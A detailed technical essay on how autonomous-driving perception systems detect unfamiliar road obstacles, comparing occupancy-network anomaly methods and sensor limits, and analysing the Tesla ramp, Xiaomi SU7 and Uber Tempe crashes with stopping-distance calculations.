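OccOoD, the method from the 2025 paper, uses both kinds of score. For compact things such as cars and people, it compares each voxel's raw class scores with the average for its predicted class. For surfaces such as road and vegetation, it uses entropy and gives that score less weight.

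ProOOD keeps the comparison of class scores and adds comparisons with two prototypes built from the network's internal features. One is the average over voxels in the current scene that the network classified confidently, and the other is a running average from training. The final anomaly score is the highest of the three results. The training average is needed when a strange object is the only thing in view that the network labels "bicyclist", because the scene's prototype would then be built from the object's own voxels and the object would look typical.

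Both methods give the lowest anomaly score to every voxel that the network labels as empty. This prevents false alarms in open air, but it also prevents either method from flagging an obstacle that the network has missed.

### AuROC and AuPRC

AuROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar voxel has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 50% for random scores and 100% if every unfamiliar voxel scores higher than every ordinary one.

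AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is essentially the average precision used for the Lost and Found dataset, but calculated over voxels instead of pixels. Random scores give an AuPRC equal to the share of unfamiliar voxels in the data, which is often below 1%.

Suppose a scene has ten voxels, two of which belong to a mattress. The mattress voxels have the second and fourth highest anomaly scores. One outranks seven of the eight ordinary voxels and the other outranks six, so the AuROC is 13/16, or 81%. Half of the voxels ranked at or above each mattress voxel belong to the mattress, so the AuPRC is 50%.

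Now suppose there are 80 ordinary voxels, with ten ranked above the first mattress voxel and 20 above the second. The AuROC is still 81%, but only one in eleven flagged voxels belongs to the mattress, so the AuPRC falls to 9%. Obstacles fill a tiny part of any driving scene, so a detector can have a high AuROC and still raise many false alarms. For example, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AuROC of 96.0% on one set of road images but an AuPRC of 69.5%.

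### Results on road images

Anomaly scoring works best on 2D images, where researchers have studied it longest. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark with hidden test labels, has one track for unusual objects anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. The table gives four methods' average precision and false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary pixels flagged at the threshold that detects 95% of the unusual ones.

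| Method | Precision, any anomaly | False alarms, any anomaly | Precision, road obstacles | False alarms, road obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe (2026) | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these methods. Like PixOOD, the method gives a high score to image features that fit none of 19 familiar classes. The segmentation model SAM 3 then outlines whole objects so that each gets a single score.

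The older Fishyscapes benchmark includes a Static set, in which researchers added unusual objects to ordinary street images. It also includes real images from Lost and Found. On the validation images, SAFe reached an average precision of 99.6% for Static and 81.3% for Lost and Found. The lower score on real images suggests that artificially added objects are easier to detect, although the very small size of many real objects may also contribute.

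SAFe also did much worse on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. After training on Cityscapes, a standard set of German street images, it still scored at least 85.8% on road obstacles, but its average precision for anomalies anywhere in the scene was only 28.7% on video and 32.1% on still images. Training on ISSU images raised these figures to 54.2% and 58.8%, so even a strong method depends on having seen ordinary scenes of the same kind.

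Part of SAFe's processing could also remove real obstacles. SAM 3 finds areas that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and SAFe gives them the lowest anomaly score, which removes any obstacle that SAM 3 mistakes for road. On the Lost and Found images, the complete refinement with SAM 3 raised the average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 11.0%. Most obstacle pixels became easier to detect, but the hardest ones became harder.

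None of this is ready for use in a car. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 235 meters in that time.

Anomaly detectors can also fail on familiar objects in the wrong place. *LARAD* argues that most methods look for unusual textures because developers train them on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs. Such a method may ignore a trash bin in the lane because trash bins are normal in street scenes. LARAD's developers instead moved objects from the background onto the road in more than 6,000 training images. An occupancy network should not need this training, since a trash bin takes up space wherever it stands.

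### OccOoD's three test sets

Zhang and colleagues extended anomaly scoring from pixels to voxels in 2025. No dataset had labels for both occupancy and unfamiliar objects, so they made their own. They used an image generator to add 26 kinds of objects to real street scenes. A depth model estimated each object's distance, and the researchers corrected the estimates with lidar measurements from the same scene. They converted the visible part of each object into voxels. Three people reviewed over 30,000 generated images and rejected those with poor quality, implausibly placed objects or no true anomaly. They kept 500 for each of two test sets, VAA-KITTI and VAA-KITTI-360.

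The third set, VAA-STU, uses real objects from *Spotting the Unexpected*, a collection of lidar recordings with unusual things on the road. The table shows OccOoD's results on all three.

| Test set | Objects | AuROC | Regional AuPRC, 0.8 m | Regional AuPRC, 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | synthetic | 65.50% | 17.15% | 31.83% |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | synthetic | 47.90% | 12.84% | 46.28% |
| VAA-STU | real | 65.37% | 3.05% | 11.39% |

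Regional AuPRC allows for small errors in position by counting a flagged voxel as correct if it is within a set distance of the object. The score rises steeply as that distance increases from 0.8 to 1.2 meters, which suggests that the network often put objects in slightly the wrong place. Some of the rise is automatic, though, because more voxels count as correct at a larger distance.

These are weak results. An AuROC of 65% is closer to chance than to reliable detection, and 47.90% is slightly worse than chance. The scoring method also had little effect on AuROC, as SGN, the network on which OccOoD builds, scored 65.40% on VAA-KITTI. OccOoD improves on SGN mainly in regional AuPRC, where SGN reached 27.10% within 1.2 meters.

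In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the rule that gives empty voxels the lowest anomaly score, and AuROC on VAA-KITTI rose from 65.50% to 76.59%. This means the network must have predicted that some obstacle voxels were empty. If it had marked every obstacle voxel as filled, the rule would have lowered the scores of ordinary voxels only, and removing it could not have raised AuROC. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to uncertainty in voxels that the network predicted to be empty, which fits this reading.

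The size of the effect doesn't show what share of voxels the network missed. Some of the "missed" voxels may be labeling errors, since the synthetic objects were positioned using estimated depth. On VAA-KITTI-360, removing the rule lowered AuROC from 47.90% to 36.72%, so the same argument cannot establish that the network missed voxels there.

### ProOOD's improvement

ProOOD is meant to correct the cause of confident mistakes as well as the anomaly scoring. Rare classes such as "bicyclist" have few training examples, so the network learns them imprecisely and tends to assign unfamiliar objects to them. ProOOD uses prototypes to make the rare classes more distinct during training and to fill in parts of the scene that the camera cannot see. In the clothing example, it reconstructed the object's shape and gave the object a much higher anomaly score than SGN had.

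The paper's abstract reports a gain of 19.34 points in regional AuPRC on VAA-KITTI. Its detailed results show a similar gain within 0.8 meters, from 8.22% with SGN to 27.86%, and a larger one within 1.2 meters, from 22.93% to 62.65%. On the real objects of VAA-STU, the score rose from 11.32% to 24.21%, still far below the maximum of 100%.

AuROC hardly improved. ProOOD with SGN reached 64.31% on VAA-KITTI and 62.11% on VAA-STU, but stayed below chance on VAA-KITTI-360, at 46.91%. AuPRC improved much more, which suggests that ProOOD ranks the most obvious anomalies higher but still gives many others low scores. One likely reason is that it cannot score what the network doesn't mark as filled. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a typical failure with small unfamiliar objects, and also trace errors to the separate network that estimates depth.

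The scores for OccOoD and ProOOD measure whether a method detects unfamiliar objects, not whether the network marks the space they fill as occupied. A network that marked this space correctly but classified every unfamiliar object as a car with high confidence would have a low AuROC, even though the vehicle using it could stop each time. A high AuROC also would not guarantee that the network had marked enough of an object for a planner to avoid it.

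### Accuracy on the "other" classes

Catch-all classes offer more direct evidence about geometry. SSCBench-KITTI-360, a benchmark of German street scenes, includes a class called "other-object". For the nine camera-based networks listed in *ProOOD*, the overlap between predicted and labeled voxels of this class ranged from 2.4% to 11.3%. OccOoD's overlap was 7.2% for this class, 28.5% for cars and 58.9% for road.

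These low scores combine several kinds of error. If a network marks an object's space as occupied but labels it a fence, the overlap for "other-object" is zero. Small errors in distance can also lower the score sharply. If an object is four voxels deep and the network places it one voxel too far away, three of the five voxels involved overlap, which gives 60%. The same error gives zero for an object one voxel deep.

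Scoring only whether space is filled or empty, regardless of class, removes the first problem. OccOoD's overlap by this measure was 46.9% on the same benchmark, so the network gets much of the geometry wrong even in ordinary scenes. But rare objects fill so few voxels that they barely affect this figure. The "other-object" class also isn't really unfamiliar, because the networks were trained on labeled examples of it.

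A better test would withhold a type of object from training and then measure how much of it the network marks as filled, whatever label it assigns. *LOC* (2025) excluded the "others" class of the Occ3D benchmark from training, and later further classes, then tested the network on scenes that contained them. But its open-set scores are again AuROC and a false-alarm rate, which measure how well the network separates unknown classes from known ones, not how much of an unknown object it marks as filled.

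### TriO's results on unfamiliar obstacles

The most direct evidence comes from *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Waabi, the company behind UnO. *TriO* presents an occupancy network that can use cameras, lidar and radar. Like UnO, the network learns from laser pulses which points in space are filled. It also predicts whether each filled point blocks the way or belongs to the ground, which addresses the problem of obstacles labeled as road.

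Software makes the labels for this second prediction from geometry alone. It fits small patches of ground to the lidar points and measures how far each point rises above its patch. The label changes from ground to obstacle at about 20 centimeters. Where the lidar result is uncertain, the software can use the slope and smoothness of surfaces estimated from the camera image. No person draws boxes or lists the objects to look for, although the depth model that supplies the estimates was trained on data made with some human help.

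The researchers trained the TriO network on Argoverse 2, a set of US city recordings, then tested it on *Spotting the Unexpected* without further training. The obstacles included chairs, balls, bags and a pair of pigeons. TriO correctly identified 71.3% of the lidar points on these obstacles, with an average precision of 81.6%.

The test treats any point with an occupancy probability below 50% as ground, so an obstacle point can be correctly identified only if TriO marked it as filled. TriO therefore marked at least 71.3% of the obstacle points as filled. The true figure may be higher, because TriO may have marked some of the missed points as filled but labeled them as ground.

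Training on geometry also worked better than training on names. When the researchers replaced their labels with ones from Grounded SAM, which finds objects from text prompts, the share of obstacle points identified fell to 54.8%. Even after the researchers looked through the scenes and added the names of the actual objects to the prompts, the best text-prompted method found only 59.5% of the obstacle points, while TriO's own labels covered 79.9%. The network also mattered. With the same labels as TriO, Waabi's earlier lidar-only networks, DIO and UnO, identified 65.6% and 25.5% of the points.

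The percentages are based on points rather than objects, so TriO might have found part of every object or missed some entirely. A large object near the car contributes far more points than a small one farther away. The false-alarm figures are also optimistic, because the ground points came from ordinary drives, not from the scenes with obstacles. In other recordings, Sykora and colleagues sometimes saw TriO mark snow and exhaust fumes as obstacles.

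TriO's results are limited as evidence about camera-only cars mainly because TriO also used lidar. In this test it used one lidar and one front camera, and Sykora and colleagues checked its predictions only at points where a laser pulse had hit something. The input therefore included the distance to each of those points, yet TriO still failed to identify 28.7% of the points on obstacles. A camera-only network has to estimate that distance from appearance and motion, and none of these tests measures how much of an unfamiliar object such a network marks as filled.

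## Small and distant objects at highway speed

A network that marks the space an unfamiliar object takes up as filled helps only if it does so while the car can still stop or change lanes. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 in China hit a concrete barrier roughly two seconds after warning its driver of an obstacle, and three people died. In September, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) drove over a metal ramp in California that its passenger had already pointed out.

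### The metal ramp

Justin Demaree, who runs the YouTube channel Bearded Tesla Guy, set out with a friend to cross the United States without taking over from FSD. About 60 miles in, their nearly new Model Y hit a metal ramp at roughly 75 mph and briefly left the ground. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that FSD did not brake or swerve. Nobody was hurt. The repair estimate exceeded $22,000, mostly for a new battery. Tesla replaced the battery under warranty because its error codes showed a fault that predated the crash.

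The trip almost certainly began in San Diego, although Carscoops gives Los Angeles, Vice's *Tesla Bros Attempted a Coast-to-Coast Trip in Self-Driving Mode* (2025) gives San Francisco, and SlashGear's *This YouTuber's Cross-Country 'Self Driving' Road Trip Shows What You Shouldn't Do* has the pair driving the other way, from Orlando. CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip*, which summarizes Demaree's own videos, gives San Diego. The distances also fit. The car reached Tucson a little over 400 miles into the trip, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far*, and Los Angeles is roughly 80 miles farther from Tucson than San Diego is.

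Reports disagree about what the object was. Jalopnik took it for a support beam and Vice for a girder, but CleanTechnica's summary says it was "apparently" a metal ramp, and Dnistran also calls it a ramp. A sloping object would help explain why the car left the ground. No report gives the object's height.

Carscoops reports that the pair had eight seconds of clear warning. Landymore's *Tesla Fans Try Coast-to-Coast Self-Driving Trip, Crash Almost Immediately* recounts that the passenger first said the object looked like roadkill, so he noticed it well before he could tell what it was. Demaree did not put his hands on the wheel until the last second, according to Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025).

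As with the truck in Taiwan, nobody outside Tesla knows whether the software failed to detect the ramp or detected it and classified it as safe to drive over.

Some evidence suggests that this was not a freak event. Jalopnik cites a test by the car-review company Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y with FSD did not avoid debris, so the tester had to steer around it. However, Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that owner David Moss later drove over 2,700 miles across the country with no interventions. His trip shows that newer software can drive that far without intervention, but it is weak evidence about how the software handles debris. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the AAA Foundation's estimate of 53,000 debris crashes is about one per 60 million miles. Drivers encounter debris far more often than they crash because of it,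 but a single trip may still include no large object in the lane.

### How far a car travels before it stops

A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes take hold and the distance it covers while braking:

d = v · t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The table uses 10 meters per second squared for hard braking, the lower of the two figures Elluswamy gave for a Tesla, and 3 for firm but ordinary braking. The shorter delay, half a second, is an assumed value for software. The longer delay, 2.3 seconds, is the average time drivers took to respond to an urgent alert, a figure TechNode attributes to NHTSA.

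| | Xiaomi, 116 km/h | Tesla, 75 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in meters per second | 32.2 | 33.5 |
| Distance covered in 2 seconds | 64 m | 67 m |
| Distance covered in 8 seconds | 258 m | 268 m |
| Hard braking, no delay | 52 m | 56 m |
| Hard braking after 0.5 seconds | 68 m | 73 m |
| Hard braking after 2.3 seconds | 126 m | 133 m |
| Ordinary braking after 0.5 seconds | 189 m | 204 m |

If the ramp was visible for eight seconds, it came into view about 268 meters away, which was far enough for a person or a computer to stop without braking hard. With hard braking, the car could have stopped just short of the ramp if the software had recognized it 73 meters away, or 2.2 seconds before impact. The software could therefore have recognized the ramp five seconds after the passenger did and still stopped the car.

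### The barrier near Tongling

On the night of March 29, 2025, three students were traveling in the cheapest version of the Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway near Tongling in Anhui province. They were using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 system. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road, and barriers directed traffic into a lane on the opposite side.

*Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* (Zhu) includes Xiaomi's summary of the car's log. At 22:36:48, with the car traveling at 116 km/h, NOA prompted the driver to hold the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow the car. One second later the driver took over, turned the steering wheel 22.06 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal to 31%. After another second she was steering 1.06 degrees to the right, with the pedal at 38%. The car hit the concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between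 22:44:26 and 22:44:28.

These times can be read in more than one way. The Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) puts the alert about two seconds before the crash, while Shanghai Observer's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) gives two to four seconds. A third newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), says the car was about 64 meters from the obstacle at the time of the alert. A car at 116 km/h travels about that far in two seconds, so the figure was probably calculated from the two-second reading of the log rather than measured at the scene.

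Whether the system could still have prevented the crash depends on which reading is right. If 64 meters were left and the car braked hard after half a second, it would have hit the barrier at about 31 km/h. It might have stopped if it matched Xiaomi's advertised stopping distance, which the Southern Metropolis Daily gives as 35.5 meters from 100 km/h. That implies a deceleration of 10.9 meters per second squared, just enough to stop within the 64 meters. If four seconds were left, or up to 129 meters, even a driver who took 2.3 seconds to react could have stopped.

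The car lost only 19 km/h. That is an average deceleration of 2.6 meters per second squared over two seconds, or 1.3 over four. The driver reacted faster than average, but if the two-second figure is right, it was already too late to avoid the crash by braking alone. Even if she had braked as hard as possible when she took over, the car would have hit the barrier at about 70 km/h.

She may have nearly steered clear of the barrier. In KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, an expert said that the barrier stood between two lanes and that the car veered left but hit it with the front passenger side. An engineer told the same reporters that a sudden turn of that size at 116 km/h could easily make the car skid. The SU7 had earned the top rating in an insurers' test of this kind of off-center collision, but the test was run at 64 km/h, and at 97 km/h the car carried 2.3 times as much energy.

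All the log data come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in showing that its system gave a warning. The car's owner, who was engaged to one of the victims, doubted the company's account.

### An occupancy network with a range of 60 meters

An industry insider told KrASIA that the SU7's system combined a top-down map of the surroundings with an occupancy network. It could detect objects up to about 100 meters away on a highway, but became much less reliable beyond 60 meters. The car had 11 cameras, one radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. The insider called distant stationary objects a known weakness and said lidar would help.

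This description of the system comes from one anonymous person and is not a finding about the crash, but it matches the log well. A car at 116 km/h covers 60 meters in 1.9 seconds, so a network that became reliable only at that distance would produce roughly the two-second warning that the Southern Metropolis Daily describes. Concrete barriers line many highways, and the system did report an obstacle. If the two-second reading is right, the network failed on early detection, the third premise of the case for occupancy networks, rather than on the second.

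In guidelines from September 2024, the Chinese government proposed much longer warnings, with at least ten seconds between a car's warning and the driver's takeover, according to TechNode. At 116 km/h, the car would have to detect the obstacle 322 meters away. Zhang Kangkang, an automotive researcher quoted by the Southern Metropolis Daily, pointed out that takeover times apply to Level 3 systems, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road at all times.

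### What Xiaomi's emergency braking ignored

The SU7 also had automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Xiaomi said worked between 8 and 135 km/h and detected cars, pedestrians and two-wheeled vehicles. The system did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks, animals or similar obstacles, according to Zhang (2025) in *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*. Xiaomi added that comparable systems from other makers worked the same way.

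Concrete barriers are not on Xiaomi's list of exclusions, but TechNode reports that the exclusions include barriers and guardrails. The speed at impact also suggests that AEB did not brake. One expert told KrASIA that AEB should have been able to cut the speed to 30 or 40 km/h, close to the 31 km/h calculated above.

The SU7 therefore had an occupancy network that did not need a list of object classes, but its automatic emergency braking (AEB) still relied on one. Xiaomi had claimed that the AEB could stop for a stationary vehicle from 135 km/h. At the SU7's advertised braking rate, stopping from that speed takes 65 meters even if the brakes engage immediately. If the claim is accurate, the SU7 could detect a parked car from farther away than the 64 meters at which it may have warned of the barrier, and it would have braked hard for the parked car.

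On September 19, 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s of this version, built between February 6, 2024, and August 30, 2025. That was nearly a third of the SU7s Xiaomi had delivered, according to Wu's (2025) *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. The notice said that in extreme conditions the highway system might not adequately recognize a hazard, warn of it or respond to it. This wording covers nearly every step from the sensors to the brakes, so it does not show which step Xiaomi had found at fault. News reports collected in the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* linked the recall to the Tongling crash.

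Xiaomi fixed the cars with a software update released that day, which refined the highway system and added a feature called dynamic speed control, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 110,000 SU7 Standard Edition EVs, Pushes Autumn OTA Upgrade* (2025). Software cannot add a lidar, but it can slow the car where its sensing range is short. Hard braking from 80 km/h takes 25 meters, less than half the distance needed from 116 km/h.

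That November, Xiaomi also announced emergency steering for speeds of 80 to 135 km/h, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi stresses safety-first philosophy as it unveils upgraded driver-assistance tech* (2025). The feature takes over when braking alone would not be enough, as was the case near Tongling if the warning came only two seconds before impact.

### A 15-centimeter object in a camera image

A concrete barrier is much larger than most debris. Suppose instead that an object 15 centimeters high lies in the lane. The number of pixel rows it fills in a camera image is:

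rows = f · h / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, h the height of the object and Z its distance. The focal length depends on the width of the image in pixels, W, and the camera's horizontal field of view, θ:

f = (W / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes 8-megapixel cameras whose images are 3,848 pixels wide and cover 52.8 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 3,880 pixels. A 1.2-megapixel camera whose images are 1,280 pixels wide and cover the same angle has a focal length of 1,290 pixels. The Lost and Found cameras fall in between, at 2,300 pixels.

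| Camera | Rows at 50 m | Rows at 100 m | Rows at 268 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 megapixels | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Lost and Found | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 megapixels | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Two or three rows of pixels are hard to use because many networks summarize the image in patches 8 to 32 pixels across, and a thin strip can disappear into a patch that is mostly asphalt. The object's width helps, since a 2-meter-wide object spans 26 columns at 100 meters even in the 1.2-megapixel image. A network may therefore detect a mark on the road long before it can determine whether the mark has any height.

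In a single image, a raised object fills the same rows of pixels as a longer flat patch of ground behind it. Seen from 1.2 meters above the road, a 15-centimeter-tall object 100 meters away fills the same rows as a dark patch of asphalt that runs from 100 to 114 meters. Shading and shape may distinguish the two, and motion also does. After the car has driven 30 meters closer, the patch would fill 6.7 rows in a Lost and Found camera and the object only 4.9. A network relying on motion alone would have to distinguish them by less than two pixels, and the car would already be slightly too close to stop, because it needs 73 meters at 75 mph and the object is only 70 meters away. The passenger in Demaree's car had the same difficulty when he mistook the ramp for roadkill, and Pinggera and colleagues note that even experienced drivers find small cargo hard to detect.

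### How many laser beams hit it

Lidar measures distance directly, so it can tell a flat patch from a raised object if its beams hit the object. A lidar scans in lines, and the gap between lines grows with distance. The long-range lidar in *TruckDrive* spreads about 100 lines over 30 degrees, or 0.3 degrees per line. At 100 meters the lines are 52 centimeters apart, so in roughly seven sweeps out of ten, every line passes above or below a 15-centimeter object. The object must be within about 29 meters for at least one line to hit it on every sweep.

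The short-range lidar on the same truck comes in a version with 128 lines spread over 45 degrees, which leaves 61 centimeters between lines at 100 meters. The sensor takes 2,048 readings per turn along each line, or one every 31 centimeters at that distance. An object 15 centimeters high and 1 meter wide would return an average of 0.8 points per sweep. That number falls with the square of the distance, so the object would return an average of five points at about 40 meters. A car at 75 mph covers 40 meters in 1.2 seconds.

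These figures assume evenly spaced lines, but some car lidars pack them more tightly near the horizon. With a spacing of 0.1 degrees, an average of about 0.9 lines would cross the object at 100 meters. A lidar that turns ten times a second also has several chances to hit the object as the car approaches, and software can combine the sweeps.

Real debris gives similarly few points. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) present the dataset on which Waabi tested TriO. They recorded unusual objects with a 128-line lidar, mostly on quiet roads where they had placed the objects themselves. A typical object was less than a meter high and returned fewer than 50 points on average. The farthest was 150 meters away. However, the dataset's standard evaluation includes only objects within 50 meters that return at least five points, partly because the training data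 had no labels beyond 50 meters. At either crash speed, a car that first detected an object at 50 meters would hit it even if it braked hard immediately.

The distance at which a lidar can detect an object also depends on the object's material. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) measured this distance for several objects. The lidar detected a stop sign and the rear of a car with a license plate at about 114 meters, because both reflect light straight back to its source. It detected a person at up to 64 meters. It received a single point from the front of a car without a plate at 30 to 50 meters, and with some paints and angles it lost the car at 25 to 30 meters. Smooth paint probably reflected the pulses away like a mirror, and a bare metal ramp could do the same. Newer lidars, however, have much longer ranges.

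Adding lines to a lidar helps less with small objects than with large ones. In the simulations in *Can you see me now?* (2024), lidars with 32, 64 and 128 lines detected nearby obstacles about equally well, but the 32-line model got worse quickly with distance. *RESOLVE* (2026) compared real lidars with 16, 64 and 128 lines at an intersection. Higher resolution typically let the software track large vehicles for about 20 more meters, but helped only marginally with small targets.

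### Voxel size and the range of the grid

An occupancy network's grid can fail to represent a small object even when the sensors detect it. The table compares a 15-centimeter object with the grids of three public benchmarks. The grid dimensions come from *OPUS-V2* (2026) and *Semantic Occupancy Prediction with Dual Range-Voxel Representation* (2026).

| Benchmark | Voxel size | Height of the object in voxels | Forward range | Time to cover it at 75 mph |
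|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occ3D (nuScenes version) | 40 cm | 0.4 | 40 m | 1.2 s |
| OpenOccupancy | 20 cm | 0.75 | 51 m | 1.5 s |
| SemanticKITTI | 20 cm | 0.75 | 51 m | 1.5 s |

The object is less than one voxel high in all three. If the road surface is near the top of a layer of voxels, the object sticks up into the next layer and fills voxels of its own. If the surface is near the bottom, the object shares its voxels with the road. The labeling software must then assign one class to both, and if that class is "road", the network learns that the space is drivable.

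All three grids are also shorter than the distance a car needs to stop from 75 mph (about 121 km/h). With hard braking and a half-second delay, a car can stop within 40 meters from about 85 km/h and within 51 meters from about 99 km/h. A network could score perfectly on any of these benchmarks and still be unable to prevent either crash. Carmakers may use longer grids in their own cars, but they reveal little about them apart from remarks like the insider's.

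Extending the grid takes much more memory and computation. The OpenOccupancy grid has 512 × 512 × 40 voxels, or about 10.5 million. If it reached 268 meters in every horizontal direction at the same resolution, it would need 287 million. Halving the edge length of each voxel would multiply that by eight. Designers can avoid much of this increase by using fine voxels only on the road ahead or by skipping empty space.

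Smaller voxels also require more accurate predictions. *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two camera networks in simulated scenes with different voxel sizes. The better network's overlap with the correct shape was 38.3% with 50-centimeter voxels, 23.1% with 10-centimeter voxels and 18.4% with 5-centimeter voxels. Overlap can fall even if a network finds objects equally well, because an error of 10 centimeters hardly matters in a coarse grid but moves a surface by two voxels in the finest one. Still, a network that makes such errors cannot reliably show a 15-centimeter object, however small its voxels are.

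### Radar and longer-range sensors

Ordinary car radar handles small objects poorly. It also has trouble with stationary objects, a problem that *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) found in every group of sources it analyzed. One source was a Volvo manual that listed slow and standing vehicles among the things the system could not detect. Small metal objects can also cause unnecessary braking, and the same paper reports two cases in which a car braked for something it could have driven over. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reports that radar mounted at railway crossings can also miss rocks, baskets and children.

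Imaging radar uses more antennas to measure height as well as direction, but its angular resolution is still coarse. A resolution of one degree, which is good for a car radar, spans 1.7 meters at a distance of 100 meters. A strong echo could reveal that a ramp is there without showing whether it is 15 centimeters or one meter high.

The long ranges reported for radar are mostly for moving objects. The system in *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* used Doppler shift to detect moving objects even at 300 meters, where their echoes were about a hundred times weaker than those from the surroundings. A ramp lying on the road has the same Doppler shift as the road around it, so this method can't distinguish the two. There seem to be few measurements of how far away radar can detect stationary debris.

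The same limit applies to the newest lidars, which measure each point's speed as well as its distance. *AevaScenes* (2026) shows one working despite severe sun glare and tests detection in separate distance bands out to 400 meters. It argues that a car at 60 mph needs that range to have about 15 seconds to react. But at 400 meters the speed reading still does not separate debris from asphalt, and the points are very sparse, as *SpotNet* (2024) notes.

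The best test of longer-range sensors so far is *TruckDrive*, recorded mainly on US highways with 8-megapixel cameras, seven long-range lidars and ten imaging radars. Its 3D labels extend to 400 meters and include lost cargo and other road obstructions. Ghilotti and colleagues tested leading driving models on it and found that their performance on 3D tasks dropped by 31% to 99% beyond 150 meters. Part of the drop occurred because the models were designed for city driving, where most datasets end at about 100 meters. The result covers all kinds of objects, and small debris is probably harder than average.

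A car can stop for the ramp without seeing 150 meters ahead, though, and some failures happen at speeds where range hardly matters. Lambert (2026), in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, describes a Tesla owner's August 2026 report that FSD had driven over a log at 32 mph without stopping. The car had Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer. At that speed, a car that brakes hard after half a second stops in about 17 meters, and at that distance even a 15-centimeter object fills 11 rows of a 1.2-megapixel image.

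## Objects that are detected and still hit

A car can detect an obstacle in good time and still hit it, because the software must also track the obstacle, predict its movement and plan a response before the car brakes. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these steps failed, because companies keep the logs private. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is an exception, because Uber gave investigators a detailed record of what its test car had detected and how the software responded.

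### Tempe, March 18, 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a modified Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures.

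The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of Herzberg in her last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
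| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected her first, and lidar followed 0.4 seconds later, when the car was about 100 meters away. That was far enough to stop without braking hard.

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of its class and from its tracking history, the list of places where the software had already detected it. The usual goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along it, so the software predicted that the vehicle would probably do so. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history and started a new one.

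Without a history, the software could not calculate a speed, which takes at least two positions:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / Δt

predicted position = x₂ + v · t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the object's positions at two moments, Δt is the time between them, and t is how far ahead the software predicts. Suppose a person is 6 meters to the left of the car's path, walking toward it at 1.5 meters per second, and the car will arrive in 4 seconds. With both positions, the formula puts the person directly in front of the car. If the software has only one position and sets v to zero, the formula leaves the person 6 meters to the side, where the car would not need to slow down.

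The software also assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other", meaning unknown, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still have projected Herzberg's path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

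Herzberg differed from an unfamiliar object such as an overturned truck because the software's list of classes included both "pedestrian" and "bicycle", but a person pushing a bicycle fitted neither class well. The software detected her but failed in the steps that depended on her class. Occupancy flow, which predicts the motion of whatever fills a voxel, could have helped because a change of class would not erase the motion estimate.

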